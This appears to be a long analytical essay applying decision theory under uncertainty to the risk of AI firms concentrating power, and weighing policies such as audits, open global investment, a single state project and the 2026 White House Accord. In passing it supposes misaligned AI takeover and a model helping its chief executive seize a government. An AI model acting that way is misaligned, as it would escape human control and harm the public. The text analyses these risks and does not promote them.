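A simple test is to lower the probability and see whether the conclusion still holds. In the worked example, the safeguard is worth its cost only if the chance of harm is above about 0.13%, so a sceptic who puts the chance at 0.03% rather than 0.3% can accept the reasoning and still reject the safeguard. Pascal could not reject the mugger's offer this way, because the mugger could always raise the reward to make up for a lower probability.

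Someone can turn the argument into a Pascal's mugging by assuming that the abuse lasts longer. The table varies the duration while holding the loss at 30% of world welfare a year, without discounting, and the welfare given up for the safeguard at 0.02 world-years.

| Duration of the abuse | Total loss (world-years) | Chance of harm at which the safeguard breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 30 | 1 in 750 |
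| 1,000 years | 300 | 1 in 7,500 |
| 1 million years | 300,000 | 1 in 7.5 million |
| 1 trillion years | 300 billion | 1 in 7.5 trillion |

If a campaigner responds to every doubt about the forecasts by moving down a row, no evidence about AI companies can count against the safeguard. Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* shows how respectable this reasoning can look. Its mugger cites research on how long the Earth will remain habitable instead of claiming magical powers. If a billion people are alive at any time for the next billion years, and each lives a century, there will be around ten quadrillion future lives. A one-in-a-quadrillion chance of preventing human extinction is then worth ten lives in expectation, which is more than enough to justify handing over a wallet.

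A very long duration does not make an argument Pascalian if the probability is reasonable. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an abusive regime, once established, would last a million years. The safeguard then has a 15-in-a-million chance of preventing a million-year regime, which is well above the risks that airlines train for. But this possibility adds 4.5 world-years to the safeguard's expected benefit, 100 times as much as the century of abuse in the worked example. By expected value alone, it would justify giving up more than four years of everyone's welfare. A government could reasonably refuse to give up that much based on a guess about the next million years, and still give up the 0.02 world-years that the century of abuse justifies on its own.

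## How to decide when the probabilities are uncertain

The worked example uses a 0.3% chance of lasting abuse by a few firms, but the published estimates are also consistent with much lower and much higher figures. A government that could say only that the risk is between 0.01% and 5% would still have to choose between adopting the safeguard and doing nothing.

It may never be possible to narrow the range of probabilities much. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), the engineer Alon Orlitsky argued that mathematics cannot supply a probability for a one-off event such as a nuclear war next year, though it can help with problems that have many similar cases, such as which of 12,000 cities terrorists will attack. He mentioned that two computer scientists, Martin Hellman and Vinton Cerf, could not agree on whether nuclear war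 even has a probability, but did agree that the risk was too high. People can make that kind of judgement without a precise figure if they only need to know whether the risk is above or below some threshold.

### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis finds the line. The analyst works out the risk at which two options are equally good, and then asks whether the true risk is likely to be above or below it. If a safeguard costs c and removes a fraction f of the risk of a harm of size L, the break-even risk is

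p* = c / (f × L).

In the worked example, the break-even probability is 0.02 / (0.5 × 30), or about 0.13%. Two advisers who put the risk at 0.5% and 4% don't need to settle their disagreement, because the safeguard is worthwhile at both figures. They would need to settle it if their figures were 0.05% and 0.5%, because the safeguard is worthwhile only at the higher one.

| Risk of lasting abuse | Expected loss from doing nothing (world-years) | Expected loss with the safeguard (world-years) |
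|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.003 | 0.0215 |
| 0.13% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.3% | 0.09 | 0.065 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 0.77 |

The break-even risk is only as reliable as the estimates of the other inputs. If the safeguard removed a fifth of the risk instead of half, and the harm were 10 world-years instead of 30, the break-even risk would be 1%.

To apply expected value to the whole range, the government would have to decide how likely each part is. If every value between 0.01% and 5% is equally likely, the average risk is 2.5%. If the risk is as likely to be between 0.01% and 0.1% as between 0.1% and 1%, and so on up the scale, the average is 0.8%. Expected value favours the safeguard either way, although on the second assumption the true risk has about a 42% chance of being below the break-even point.

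### Rules for choosing with a range

Other rules do without these weights. Under maximin expected utility, the government evaluates each option using whichever probability in the range is worst for it, and chooses the option that does best on this test. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, write the value of an option f as

J(f) = min E_P[u(f)],

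where E_P[u(f)] is the expected utility of f under a probability distribution P, and the minimum is over every distribution in the set that the person takes seriously.

Minimax regret chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret at a given level of risk is how much worse it does than the best option at that level. If the risk is 5%, doing nothing has a regret of 1.5 − 0.77 = 0.73 world-years. If the risk is 0.01%, the safeguard has a regret of 0.0185 world-years.

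The Hurwicz rule takes a weighted average of an option's best and worst expected results. The weight represents how optimistic the decision-maker is. Siniscalchi's *Plausible Priors* lists the rule alongside maximin expected utility.

| Rule | What it compares | Do nothing (world-years) | Safeguard (world-years) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, risk of 0.3% | Expected loss | 0.09 | 0.065 | Safeguard |
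| Expected value, risk of 0.1% | Expected loss | 0.03 | 0.035 | Do nothing |
| Maximin expected utility | Highest expected loss in the range | 1.5 | 0.77 | Safeguard |
| Minimax regret | Largest regret | 0.73 | 0.0185 | Safeguard |
| Hurwicz, 50% weight on the best case | Weighted loss | 0.75 | 0.40 | Safeguard |
| Hurwicz, 99% weight on the best case | Weighted loss | 0.018 | 0.029 | Do nothing |

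The Hurwicz rule favours the safeguard unless the weight on the best case exceeds about 97.5%. Hardly anyone is that optimistic, so the argument for the safeguard seems strong, but each rule has assumptions that could change the result.

Maximin expected utility ranks options by their expected utility under the worst probability, not by their worst outcome. A government that considered only the worst outcomes would reject the safeguard, because the worst outcome is a loss of 30 world-years without it and 30.02 with it. That approach would never favor a precaution that only makes a disaster less likely.

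Gilboa and Schmeidler derive their rule from conditions on a person's preferences. One is uncertainty aversion. For example, if you are betting on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions, you might not care which colour you bet on, but prefer to let a coin toss choose, since your chance of winning is then exactly half whatever the urn contains. Another condition is certainty-independence, which means that mixing both options with the same fixed outcome never changes which is better. It is a weaker version of Independence, the principle that people who ignore small probabilities violate.

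Maximin also uses the worst case for the safeguard itself. If the government thinks the safeguard might remove anywhere from none to half of the risk, the worst case with it is an expected loss of 1.52 world-years, compared with 1.5 for doing nothing, so maximin now favours doing nothing. Minimax regret still favours the safeguard, because the most the government could regret by adopting it is the 0.02 world-years it gave up.

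A stranger weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can reverse the decision. Suppose the government could also subsidise faster AI development. Compared with doing nothing, this would gain 0.8 world-years if the risk is 0.01%, but would bring the expected loss to 3 world-years if the risk is 5%. The largest regrets are now 0.80 for doing nothing, 0.82 for the safeguard and 2.23 for the subsidy. The government therefore does nothing, although it would have chosen the safeguard if the subsidy had not been an option.

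### Adjusting a doubtful estimate

Another approach is to keep expected value but correct the estimates that go into it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He objected to donors who multiply several guesses together and treat the product as the value of a donation, however rough the guesses are.

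His example is BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by users' reviews. The site in effect gives every beer ten extra reviews at the overall average, which was 3.66 out of 5 when he wrote, to keep a beer with one enthusiastic review from topping the list. A beer with a single five-star review therefore scores 3.78, and one with a hundred five-star reviews scores 4.88.

The same idea applies to policies. Let the prior for how much good such policies do have mean m and standard deviation s, and let the estimate be x, with an error whose standard deviation is e. If both follow normal distributions, the adjusted value is

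m + (x − m) × s² / (s² + e²).

Long before he ran Anthropic, Dario Amodei worked out for GiveWell the mathematics of adjusting an estimate toward a prior. The adjustment hardly changes a precise estimate but moves a very rough one almost all the way to the prior.

In the worked example, the safeguard saves an estimated 0.045 world-years and loses 0.02. Suppose the loss is well known, but the typical proposal of this kind prevents nothing, so the prior for the benefit is centred on zero. The safeguard is then worthwhile only if the estimate gets at least 44% of the weight. If the estimate's error is as large as the spread of the prior, the estimate gets 50%, and the safeguard is barely worthwhile. If the error is twice as large, the estimate gets 20%, the benefit shrinks to 0.009 world-years, and the safeguard is no longer worthwhile. An estimate built from five or six guesses could easily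 have an error that large.

Karnofsky is particularly critical of people who say that their calculation is 99.99% likely to be wrong but that the remaining 0.01% chance is still enough to support their conclusion. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone makes a claim of size X with an error that is also X. The adjusted value is X / (X² + 1), which falls from 0.5 for a claim of 1 to about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.01 for a claim of 100, so extravagant claims count for less than modest ones. The criticism applies to the argument about small chances of transformative AI whenever its defenders pick a low probability to be cautious but leave their other guesses unchanged.

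But this result depends on the shape of the prior. The philosopher Toby Ord replied in a comment that a normal or log-normal prior is wrong for cases like Pascal's mugging. If policies occasionally do enormous amounts of good or harm, a large estimate should shrink much less. Ord also pointed out that Karnofsky was criticising bad calculations of expected value, not the aim of maximising it.

The spread of the prior can matter as much as its shape. Another commenter, David Barry, started from an estimate of $100 per life saved for a kind of charity thought to be among the most effective 5%. He calculated that the average is about $260 per life if most charities' cost-effectiveness lies within a factor of ten, and $4,500 if it varies by a factor of 10,000. Nobody has a comparable list of past safeguards against new technologies from which to take a prior. GiveWell mostly relies on intuition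 instead, and Karnofsky admits that people can use intuition as an excuse to believe what they want.

### The optimizer's curse

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to do worse than its estimate, even if all the estimates are unbiased, because a high estimate is often high partly by luck. Suppose 20 proposed safeguards all have a true net value of zero, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02 world-years. On average, the highest estimate will be a gain of 0.037 world-years, which is more than the 0.025 estimated for the safeguard in the worked example.

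The effect is smaller when the options really differ a lot, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed when they corrected an error in their original simulation. It is therefore worst in a field where nobody can yet tell good proposals from bad ones. Someone who compares the expected losses from many risks and campaigns against the largest has probably also chosen one whose estimate is too high.

The usual remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average for its group. Karnofsky's adjustment is much the same, although Coverage Critic (2019) notes that he did not mention the curse directly. Shrinking requires some idea of how good the options in the group are on average and how much they really differ. Readers cannot judge either from a report that presents only the winning safeguard.

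### The dismal theorem

Both corrections make a doubtful estimate count for less. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) argues that in some situations doubt has the opposite effect, so that the less anyone knows about the probability of an extreme disaster, the more society should pay to avoid it.

His result, which he calls the dismal theorem, concerns how much people would give up now for one more unit of consumption in the future. An extra unit is worth more when people are poorer. In his standard model, it is worth C^(−η) if future consumption is C times today's, where η measures people's aversion to risk. With η = 2, a common estimate, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much if consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much if it falls to a hundredth.

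To find the expected value of the extra unit, we multiply each of these figures by its probability and add them up. If y is the logarithm of future consumption and f(y) its probability density, the sum is proportional to

∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy.

As y falls towards worse disasters, the first term grows exponentially. The total stays finite only if the probability shrinks fast enough to compensate, which it does if y has a normal distribution with a known spread. But people must estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and the true spread may be larger than their estimate. Allowing for this turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. The total is then infinite for any finite amount of data.

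Weitzman limits the loss by setting a minimum level of consumption, because he does not think society should pay an infinite amount. That minimum depends on how much society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction, and the answer depends heavily on this willingness to pay. If it is 1,000 times annual consumption, his formula implies that people would give up about 83% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of the end of life on Earth. If it is 100 times, they would give up a third. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, but ignoring the worst cases is equally arbitrary.

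The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem requires very strong assumptions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) works through a simpler version, in which the probability of very low consumption follows a power law. The result is infinite only if the tail is fat, the coefficient of risk aversion exceeds one plus the power law's exponent, and an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. He finds this last assumption unrealistic, because it implies that society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance that the asteroid existed.

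Nordhaus estimated how fat the tail might be from ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in 1.1% of cases. The tail exponent was about 4.2 for all disasters and about 2.4 for those in which output fell by more than 70%. With an exponent of 3, the theorem would hold only if risk aversion were at least 4, a higher value than economists usually observe. However, these data do not include a worldwide catastrophe, and Weitzman's main point is that we can learn little from past experience about events outside its range.

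The theorem does not apply directly to the worked example, because the loss is never more than 30% of welfare in any year, but the loss could last indefinitely. Suppose an abusive regime always lasts at least 50 years, and the chance that it lasts longer than t years is (50/t)^k. If k is above 1, the average duration is 50k/(k − 1) years, which is 100 years when k is 2 and 550 years when k is 1.1. If k is 1 or less, the average is infinite. There have been no AI-backed regimes from which to estimate k. Any constant discount rate above zero would make the total loss finite, although discounting does not help in Weitzman's model, where the problem is the severity of the loss.

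Nordhaus also notes that the original theorem does not include policies. A disaster that no policy can prevent may account for most of the expected loss without affecting what anyone should do. He suggests a useful test, based on building rules near an earthquake fault. Planners first work out how far from the fault houses should be if they consider only once-a-century earthquakes, then include rarer and rarer ones. If the recommended distance levels off, they have considered enough of the tail. If regimes last as long as the formula above implies, the amount worth paying for the safeguard levels off when k is greater than 1, but when k is 1 or less it keeps growing as longer regimes are included, unless the government discounts the future.

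### Precautionary principles

Weitzman calls his theorem a "generalized precautionary principle" and asks whether taking it too literally would freeze all progress. People have asked the same question about the ordinary precautionary principle, which has weak and strong forms.

Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment uses similar wording. A government that accepted this principle could not dismiss the safeguard merely because estimates of the risk run from 0.01% to 5%. But it would still need the break-even calculation to decide whether the safeguard was cost-effective.

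Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, nobody may go ahead with an activity that might cause serious harm until they have shown that it is safe. This would stop any company from building transformative AI, because no company could prove that it would not abuse the resulting power.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids inaction as well as action. Regulation creates risks too, so a regulator who must avoid every possible serious harm has no permitted choice. Banning an AI system might delay a cure, and putting the system under state control might help a future dictator. Sunstein argues that the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

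He defends a narrower version for catastrophes. If an outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability, it can make sense to choose the option with the least bad worst case, provided the government also considers the losses and new dangers the precaution would create. The safeguard in the example seems to qualify, since it would reduce everyone's welfare by about a week's worth and could prevent a century of abuse. It is hard to tell when a probability is truly unknown. A government that can put the probability between 0.01% and 5% has some information, but a campaigner who dislikes the lower figures has an incentive to claim that the probability is unknown.

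### Consent

All of these rules treat the decision as one person's choice about their own future, but in practice a few developers take risks that billions of people bear. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, begins with a taxi driver at a rising drawbridge who asks his passengers whether he should try to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse, but the driver did ask them. Häggström, writing just before OpenAI released GPT-5, observes that Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives might be at stake.

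The paper is about AI killing everyone, not about firms taking control, but its argument about consent also applies here, because expected value adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. Suppose a project would give its owners an expected gain of 0.2 world-years and everyone else an expected loss of 0.09 world-years. The total is favourable, but the people who would lose have a reasonable complaint if nobody asked them and nobody will compensate them.

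Requiring every person's consent would be unworkable. If everyone on Earth could refuse a large engineering project the way a patient can refuse a treatment, one person could stop any such project. Häggström concludes that medical informed consent does not fit these cases and calls instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. An election in one country would still leave out most of the people affected, and he wants binding international agreements to follow national regulation.

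Some risks are too small to need anyone's permission. Häggström would not object to a one-in-10³⁰ chance of catastrophe, since crossing the street is more dangerous. For larger risks, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposes that each person name their "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept in return for advanced AI. His own is 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases. A government could make the same mistake by approving each step towards concentrated control because that step looked safe enough.

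Consent matters more for entrenchment than for most risks. People who let a factory open nearby can later vote to close it, but people who let a firm acquire unchecked power may be unable to reverse that decision. A safeguard also burdens people who may not want it, but a later legislature can repeal it. This difference seems a good reason to put more of the burden of proof on developers than on the regulator, even when the expected value of going ahead is positive. It does not show how strict the regulator should be.

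### Which rules help with doubtful numbers

In the two-option example, maximin expected utility, minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule each give the same answer as expected value calculated at one risk level in the range, although they seem to avoid choosing a single probability. This happens because the expected loss from each option rises in a straight line as the risk rises. Maximin is equivalent to assuming a risk of 5%, minimax regret to assuming the midpoint, about 2.5%, and the Hurwicz rule to assuming a point that depends on the chosen weight.

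The choice therefore depends heavily on the top of the range, which probably has the least evidence behind it. If the government lowered the top from 5% to 0.2%, minimax regret would favour doing nothing, and so would the Hurwicz rule with any weight above 35% on the best case. Maximin would still favour the safeguard at 0.2%, but not at 0.1%. A government that cannot defend 0.3% as its best estimate will find it no easier to defend 5% as its upper limit. It can use these rules to express its attitude to uncertainty, but doing so hides the doubt about the numbers unless it explains where the range came from.

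A stricter test removes the doubt within the range. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice "objectively rational" only if the chosen option is at least as good as the alternative on every probability in the set. If the safeguard means giving up 0.02 world-years, neither it nor doing nothing passes, since the safeguard is worse at 0.01% and better at 5%. But a safeguard that halved the risk and meant giving up less than 0.0015 world-years, or about 13 hours of everyone's welfare, would be better at every probability from 0.01% upwards, so people who disagreed about the risk by a factor of 500 could all support it.

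For a more expensive safeguard, break-even analysis is the most transparent of these methods because it shows where people disagree. A supporter of the safeguard at its original cost has to argue that the risk is above one in 750, while an opponent has to argue that the risk is lower or that one of the other figures is wrong.

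## What the argument implies for policy

A government could accept that control of AI by a few firms carries a large expected loss and still not know what to do about it. Suppose another risk has an expected loss of 1 world-year, about eleven times the 0.09 in the worked example, but the best available action prevents only 1% of that loss and causes a loss of 0.02 world-years itself. The action does more harm than good, because it saves only 0.01 world-years. The safeguard in the worked example is worth having against a much smaller loss because it removes half of that loss.

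A policy can also create new risks. Its net value is

Δp × L − c − Δq × M,

where Δp is the reduction in the chance of abuse by firms, L is the harm that abuse would do, c is the policy's cost, Δq is any increase in the chance of some other disaster, and M is the harm that disaster would do. For the safeguard, this comes to 0.0015 × 30 − 0.02 = 0.025 world-years if it creates no new risk.

### Turning the argument round

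Someone who worries more about misuse by many organisations than about abuse by a few firms can use the same argument to reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that the advance has a 5% chance of happening, that thousands of organisations then have a 50% chance of getting access to it, and that, if they do, there is a 12% chance that one of them uses it to cause a lasting catastrophe. The risk is 0.3%, as in the worked example, but the obvious precaution is now to restrict the best models to a few firms.

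A general preference for caution is not enough to decide which version of the argument to act on, because people who want to prevent a disaster can fear different ones. TVW, the public affairs broadcaster of Washington state, reported two such views. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) said that superintelligent AI built with current methods would go catastrophically wrong. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control", because he expects AI to mediate everything people read and hear.

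If the safeguard works by widening access, and misuse would be as harmful as abuse by firms, the safeguard does net harm once it raises the chance of misuse by more than 0.025/30, or about 0.08 percentage points. That is a little over half of the 0.15-point reduction in risk from firms. If each organisation that gained access had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing such a catastrophe over the 15 years, about 830 of them would cancel the benefit.

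Misuse might not be equally harmful, though. An engineered epidemic that killed 5% of the world's people, each with 40 years left to live, would cause a loss of 2 world-years. The safeguard could then raise the risk of misuse by up to 1.25 percentage points before it did net harm. Human extinction would cause a loss of 40 world-years even if we count only people alive today, which lowers the limit to about 0.06 percentage points. People who expect misuse to cause survivable disasters therefore have more reason to favour wide access than people who expect it to cause extinction.

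80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best capabilities widely when that is safe, and otherwise with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and outside auditors. If each had the same one-in-a-million chance of misusing them, fifty such bodies would add only 0.005 percentage points of risk. Wider sharing might even reduce misuse by letting more people use AI for defence, though this depends on the models having good safeguards.

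### Who gains from each option

The main options differ in whom they empower, so a policy that weakens firms may strengthen someone else who is just as dangerous.

| Option | Who gains power | Risks it should lower | Risks it may raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider access to the best models | Users, smaller firms, other countries | Abuse by firms | Misuse by individuals and groups |
| Outside audits and transparency | Auditors, regulators, the public | Abuse by firms; misaligned takeover | Leaks of sensitive information; abuse by officials |
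| Competition law | Rival firms and customers | One firm pulling far ahead | Racing that neglects safety |
| Widely held ownership | Investors around the world | Narrow sharing of profits; seizure by a state | Weaker state control of the firm |
| A single state-backed project | The government and the project's managers | Racing between Western firms | Coups and permanent dictatorship |
| Agreements between firms to slow down | The leading firms, or whoever sets the terms | Accidents and misaligned takeover | Collusion; barriers to new firms |

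Audits and transparency have the fewest serious drawbacks. Audits for secret loyalties make it harder for either a person or an AI to tamper with a system's goals. 80,000 Hours adds that someone seeking power would find it harder to exploit an audit than a detailed study of how coups might work. It also suggests protecting whistleblowers, training AI to follow the law, and writing government contracts so that no supplier gains too much influence. These measures help only if somebody can act on what the auditors find. For example, if an auditor discovers that a company's military systems obey its chief executive, a regulator must be willing to shut them down.

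Competition authorities can block mergers, break companies up, or stop a cloud provider from favouring its own AI developer. They are less able to stop a company from pulling ahead through better research, and large cases can take years. In the earlier breakdown of the chance of concentrated control, halving the chance that outside checks fail reduced the overall chance twice as much as halving the chance of a runaway leader. If that breakdown is roughly right and the two tasks are equally hard, a government should put more effort into audits than into preventing the number of firms from falling.

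Any of these policies could backfire. 80,000 Hours warns that publicity about concentrated power might give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or start a race to seize it first. It therefore recommends less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs". This change seems unlikely to influence a chief executive who has already considered a coup, but it might make legislation easier to pass.

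### Widely held ownership

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AI development to companies but letting people and governments everywhere buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom thinks the present system already roughly resembles this. The proposal relies on property law, which is well tested, and rival states that owned shares would have less reason to sabotage the companies or race against them.

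He compares his model with an American state project using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. Even if every American had an equal stake in the state project, the other 95.8% of the world's people would have none, which gives a coefficient of about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership. Both arrangements are very unequal, but wide shareholding is slightly less so, and taxes on the companies' profits would increase that advantage.

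This comparison is more informative about money than about control. Bostrom's illustration includes ordinary shares with one vote each and founders' shares with 1,000. If founders' shares made up 2% of the total and the rest were ordinary shares, the founders would have about 95% of the votes. Bostrom says votes should ideally be widely distributed too, but a company could satisfy much of his proposal while its founders remained in charge.

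The number of companies matters even more. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one or several. With one, governments might subsidise the chosen company, restrict its competitors' access to chips and waive competition law so that it could buy those competitors. This would deliberately create the runaway leader that makes concentrated control most likely. His one argument for a single company is that it could refuse to make a harmful product without a rival making it instead.

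Under either version the host government could still block a product or halt development, but it would have given up the option of taking over the company. Spreading data centres across several countries, as Bostrom suggests, would replace some of this protection, since other governments could seize the ones on their territory if the American government broke its promises. They might also seize them if the company broke its promises, although a company that controlled essential services could make that very damaging for them.

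### One Western project

The most direct way to reduce the number of companies would be to merge the leading Western efforts into one. Davidson and Hadshar analysed how such a merger would affect racing, security and the distribution of power. Their best guess is that it would be "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, but they are very uncertain.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, although teams inside the project might still compete. Its effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling computing power might give the United States a longer lead and therefore more time to be careful. But a large project would be bureaucratic, and China might respond by centralising its own work and trying harder to steal American models. A single project would be easier to secure in some ways, with fewer systems to defend and more government help, but it would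 also be a more attractive target. Davidson and Hadshar think a merger is more likely to keep models from terrorists than from China, which has the resources to keep trying to steal them.

The effect on power is clearer, because the merged project would have no rivals to expose its misconduct and little commercial reason to sell its best models to anyone else. It would also work more closely with the government, so neither could easily restrain the other. Its founders could require it to let other companies adapt and sell its models, and forbid it to lobby or buy media companies. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that these rules would survive once the project became powerful. Without competitors, the project would not need to serve customers to stay in business, and would do so only while the rules lasted.

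Davidson and Hadshar list several ways they could be wrong. Perhaps only a central project could keep dangerous models secure, or governments will fail to regulate a race between companies. The risks of misaligned takeover and of spreading dangerous technology might also outweigh the risk of concentrated power. They doubt this, but they haven't modelled it, and they put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues' estimates. Suppose a merger lowered the chance of a misaligned takeover from 10% to 8% and raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 2% to 3%. The merger would be an improvement if the dictatorship were less than twice as bad as the takeover.

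An analyst who counted only abuse by firms would call the merger a success even if it produced a dictator. Davidson and Hadshar think it is more useful to improve how things would go with either one project or several than to push for either, partly because a competent government could run one project well or regulate several.

### Many competing AIs

In *Plural AI* (Naam 2026), a reprinted interview, the technologist Ramez Naam makes the opposite case, that concentrated power is the greatest danger from AI and that spreading the technology widely makes people safer. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, and his father learned how much the government had lied only after reading uncensored books in America.

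Naam compares AI to the printing press and the internet rather than to nuclear weapons. He cites a 1501 order in which the pope warned that printing could spread serious evils and said the Church had to control the presses. Naam says the Church was right to be afraid, but only because printing threatened its own power. He also thinks frontier AI is less prone to monopoly than people assume, because customers can switch models very easily. In his view, several companies with closed models would be much safer than one, and they could use their AIs to check one another's. He thinks open-weight models would add further protection.

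Naam expects defenders against hacking to win in the long run if they have access to good AI, but he accepts that attackers have the advantage for now. He notes that many attackers already trick closed commercial models into helping them, so keeping models closed doesn't prevent misuse. This is a reasonable point about software, which its makers can often repair within days, but it is weaker for biology, because nobody can update the human immune system that quickly. 80,000 Hours treats easier access to bioweapons as one of the main reasons to worry about misuse.

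Competition between AIs may not last either. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a study of extinction risk, Growiec and Prettner (2026) expect the best AI system to keep improving itself until it dominates the others. They add that even a lasting balance between powerful AIs would be bad for human influence. Naam's proposal is meant to keep people in control, so it would fail if the AIs kept each other in check but no longer needed people.

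Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Part of the disagreement is therefore a question of fact that capability tests could help answer. A possible compromise is for a government to encourage several companies to compete while restricting the open release of any model that testers find able to help make a biological weapon. This would give up some of the protection Naam wants from open models but keep most of the competition between suppliers.

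### Agreements to slow down

In 2026 the leading companies discussed slowing down together. Amodei publicly called for a slower pace, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk endorsed the call. Chen (2026) writes in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* that this helped the largest companies present themselves as the natural choice to write safety rules, which they can afford to follow more easily than smaller rivals can. A bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress for laws on AI safety and transparency that would not shield the leading companies from competition.

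An agreement could entrench the companies even if their motives, which are hard to judge, were entirely sincere. It could also reduce concentration by making a runaway leader less likely. In the earlier breakdown, lowering the chance of a runaway leader from 25% to 15% would reduce the chance of concentrated control from 20% to 16%. But if regular cooperation also helped the companies resist regulation together, and raised the chance that checks fail from 10% to 15% when there are several firms, the total would return to about 20%. The agreement might still be worth having for the accidents it prevented, but it would not have reduced the chance of concentrated control.

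If the companies decide privately when each may release a product, their agreement is hard to distinguish from a cartel. A public body could instead set the pace of releases, exempt small developers whose models pose little danger, and make the agreement expire unless legislators renew it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, leaves most of these decisions to the companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that President Trump signed the Accord with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign. The companies promised to monitor their models, appoint an internal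 team to check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of the board oversee all of this, but the Accord is not legally enforceable.

None of these commitments deals with concentrated power. The controls are supposed to ensure that a company's technology "behaves as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A model that helped the company's chief executive take over a government would still be behaving as he intended. The outside auditor and the board committee might notice such a plan, but the Accord creates no common government-appointed auditor or single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Its signatories will also meet regularly to set shared standards, which could improve safety but would also give the largest companies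 early influence over any law based on those standards.

A separate American scheme comes closer to an outside check. TVW reports that developers voluntarily let US intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release. This should help officials understand what the companies can do. But a company that meant to misuse its best model might never release it. The scheme also gives the agencies privileged knowledge that they could misuse.

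### What economists would pay

Economists usually price a danger by asking how much people would pay to avoid it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million that US government agencies commonly use as the value of preventing one death. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US output per person of about $85,000. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%, although Jones doesn't claim this was the right amount.

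How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's model, people choose a share s of output to spend on reducing the risk, and the best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here δ is the remaining risk of extinction, V is the value of the rest of a person's life measured in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 2% of output.

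In Jones's full model, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output a year for ten years on reducing the risk. The model assumes that the risk is 1%, that spending could eliminate at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's output would eliminate a quarter of it. In 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1%, but in a third of them it was zero because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce. In January 2026, according to Stanford GSB (2026), Jones put minimum spending at 1% of American output, or more than $310 billion a year.

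Jones's model supports enormous spending on a 1% risk, but it also has a break-even point. If we keep his main assumptions but lower the risk to 0.3%, optimal spending is about 2.6% of output a year. Below a risk of about 0.24%, optimal spending is zero, because even the first dollar would save too little to justify spending it.

Growiec and Prettner ask whether a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would develop transformative AI at all. They weigh much faster growth against the chance that a misaligned AI takes over and immediately kills everyone. If growth would rise to 30% a year and the planner discounts the future at 3% a year, the planner should go ahead only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%.

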